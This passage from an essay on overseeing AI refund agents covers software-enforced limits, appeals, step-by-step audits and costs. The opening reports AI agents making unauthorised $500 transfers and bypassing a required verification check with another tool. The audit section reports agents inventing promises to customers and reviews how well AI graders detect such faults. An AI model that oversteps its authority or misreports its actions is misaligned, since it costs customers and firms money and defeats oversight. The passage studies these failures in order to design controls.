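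Written instructions don't reliably restrain a model. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed another required check by using a different tool. The payment software should therefore enforce the limits. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a customer service system, where the model can propose a handover but fixed rules determine whether it happens.

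Customers need a limit on when an AI agent can refuse a remedy, in addition to the payment cap that protects the firm. The agent might have permission to pay up to $100 when the records confirm the firm's fault. It could refuse only after searching those records, and it would have to hand the case to a person if the customer's version of events conflicted with them.

The software can run the search and block the refusal until a result comes back. Confirming that a step took place is easy. In *trajectory-judge*, a program with eight fixed rules caught every refund issued without the required eligibility check. Confirming that the software searched in the right place is harder, because the warehouse may have filed the entry under the number on the wrong label.

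The case for a compulsory fault check is based on a calculation rather than a trial, and the result depends mainly on what share of the firm's errors the log records. A firm could estimate that share cheaply by investigating a few hundred past refusals by hand and checking how many of the errors it finds were logged.

### Written reasons and appeals

Some agencies require written reasons only from staff who disagree with the algorithm. In an example Green gives, staff at Allegheny County's child welfare department had to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still needed to evaluate.

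A firm could require the same short note for every refusal, to avoid making it harder to override the advice than to agree with it. The note would say what the customer reported, which records the employee checked and why refusal is still right. The employee should write it before seeing the advice. In Yan's experiment, trainee teachers who judged first chose the right reason in 58.5% of cases with misleading advice, compared with 40.6% for those who saw the advice first. They picked from four options, so this is only indirect evidence about reasons people write themselves.

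Appeals help only customers who use them. Green objects that a right to human review leaves people to seek help after they have been harmed, and that many won't know how. If 20% of wrongly refused customers appeal and reviewers correct 80% of those refusals, appeals fix only 16% of the mistakes. A better refusal letter might raise that figure by giving customers something specific to dispute. For example, a customer whose parcel came late could dispute the statement "We searched our records and found no delivery problem."

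An appeal should go to a new reviewer, who records a decision before seeing the original one. Choosing a senior colleague isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. The new reviewer also needs to look for more information than the first did, or they will probably confirm the refusal.

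### Audits of closed cases

An auditor who reads only the customer's request and the final reply can miss faults in how the agent handled the case. In August 2026, *trajectory-judge* tested this with AI graders on a simulated refund desk. It took 100 correctly handled cases and made 300 faulty versions, each with a single inserted fault. Some of these faults don't show in the reply. For example, a refund of the right amount produces the same message whether or not the agent checked eligibility.

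A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was shown only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of cases with each of the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. But it flagged the matching correct cases just as often, so it was not detecting these faults. A manager who looked only at the share of faulty cases it flagged could easily have thought it was working. If 5% of real cases were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be right.

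When the same model could see every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct cases. It still did badly on promises that the agent had invented in its reply. It caught one invented sentence, about a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. In one that it missed, the agent told the customer that the firm had cancelled a subscription, but the records showed no cancellation. An auditor should therefore check the reply separately against the records.

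The graders were small models, and a larger one might do better. The inserted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. When a Qwen model handled 60 cases itself, 13 went wrong because it stopped too early, and the step-by-step grader flagged only six of those 13.

An auditor who read every step correctly would still pass the warehouse refusal if the agent had followed its procedure, so the auditor also has to find out what happened to the parcel. The random sample has to be large enough too. If 100 sampled refusals included no wrongful ones, the true rate could still be 3.6%, or 1,800 customers a year at a firm that refuses 50,000.

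Audits should also cover employees' exceptions, since most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. Green suggests tracking overrides for racial disparities, which might have exposed the gap in the Chicago shops. The audit results would also give the firm the accuracy figures it needs for the handover rule.

### The warehouse case from request to audit

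| Step | Who decides | Who answers inside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer what happened | AI agent | Head of customer service, who sets the questions |
| Search the fault records | Software | Operations manager, who maintains the records |
| Pay, refuse or hand over | AI agent, within fixed limits | Head of customer service, who sets the limits |
| Review a case after a handover | Employee | Employee for weighing the facts; their manager for the facts, time and power available |
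| Hear an appeal | Second employee | Appeals manager |
| Audit closed cases | Auditor outside customer service | Senior executive, who can suspend the AI agent |

On day 45 the customer requests the $60 and, when the AI agent asks, says the parcel came late. The software searches the log by order number and finds nothing, because the warehouse filed its entry under the number on the wrong label. The customer's statement now conflicts with the records, so the agent has to hand over the case.

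The employee calls the warehouse, which finds the misfiled entry. The employee then records a decision to pay the $60. The screen only shows the AI system's recommendation after this decision is recorded. The system recommends refusing the refund, and the screen lists the policy and the order dates as the records it read. The employee already knew both, so they keep their decision and issue the refund. The operations manager is accountable for the misfiled entry.

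Suppose the employee had refused without ringing anyone. If they had enough time and didn't bother, they should answer for it. If their manager allowed only two minutes per case, the manager should answer for it instead, which keeps the employee out of the moral crumple zone. The firm is responsible to the customer in either case.

### Costs

The table applies the same invented figures to 1,000 late returns, 100 of which are the firm's fault. A log search costs $2 and finds 80% of errors. A review costs $16 and is optimistically assumed to always find the truth.

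| Procedure | Searches and reviews | Wrongful refusals left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | $0 | 100 | $24,000 |
| Search the log | $2,000 | 20 | $6,800 |
| Search, then review the 151 cases where the customer reports a late delivery that the log doesn't show | $4,416 | 4 | $5,376 |
| Search, then review all 920 remaining refusals | $16,720 | 0 | $16,720 |

The log search provides most of the benefit. Reviewing the 151 conflicting cases adds a little more, but if the reviewers find fewer than about ten of the 16 wronged customers in that group, the search alone is cheaper. Reviewing every refusal costs far more than it saves. Even the targeted reviews cost more than they save if customers learn that reporting a late delivery gets them a review and half of those the firm hasn't wronged start reporting one.

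Customers also have to wait while someone rings the warehouse. Judging first probably adds little to that delay. The doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Leaving more decisions to people also makes the decisions less consistent. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI system to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the cases it flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. Two warehouse customers with the same evidence could get different answers from different employees.

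Loss of skill is harder to quantify. Green cites older research suggesting that people's skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their job. Employees who see only the conflicting cases may forget what an ordinary late return looks like, so the firm might give them some routine cases to decide without AI.

Staff who come to disagree with an AI system less often may not have lost their skill. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots an AI system flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. A firm could tell which is true of its own staff by occasionally giving them test cases in which the warehouse is known to have made an error but the AI recommends refusing a remedy, though this takes more staff time.
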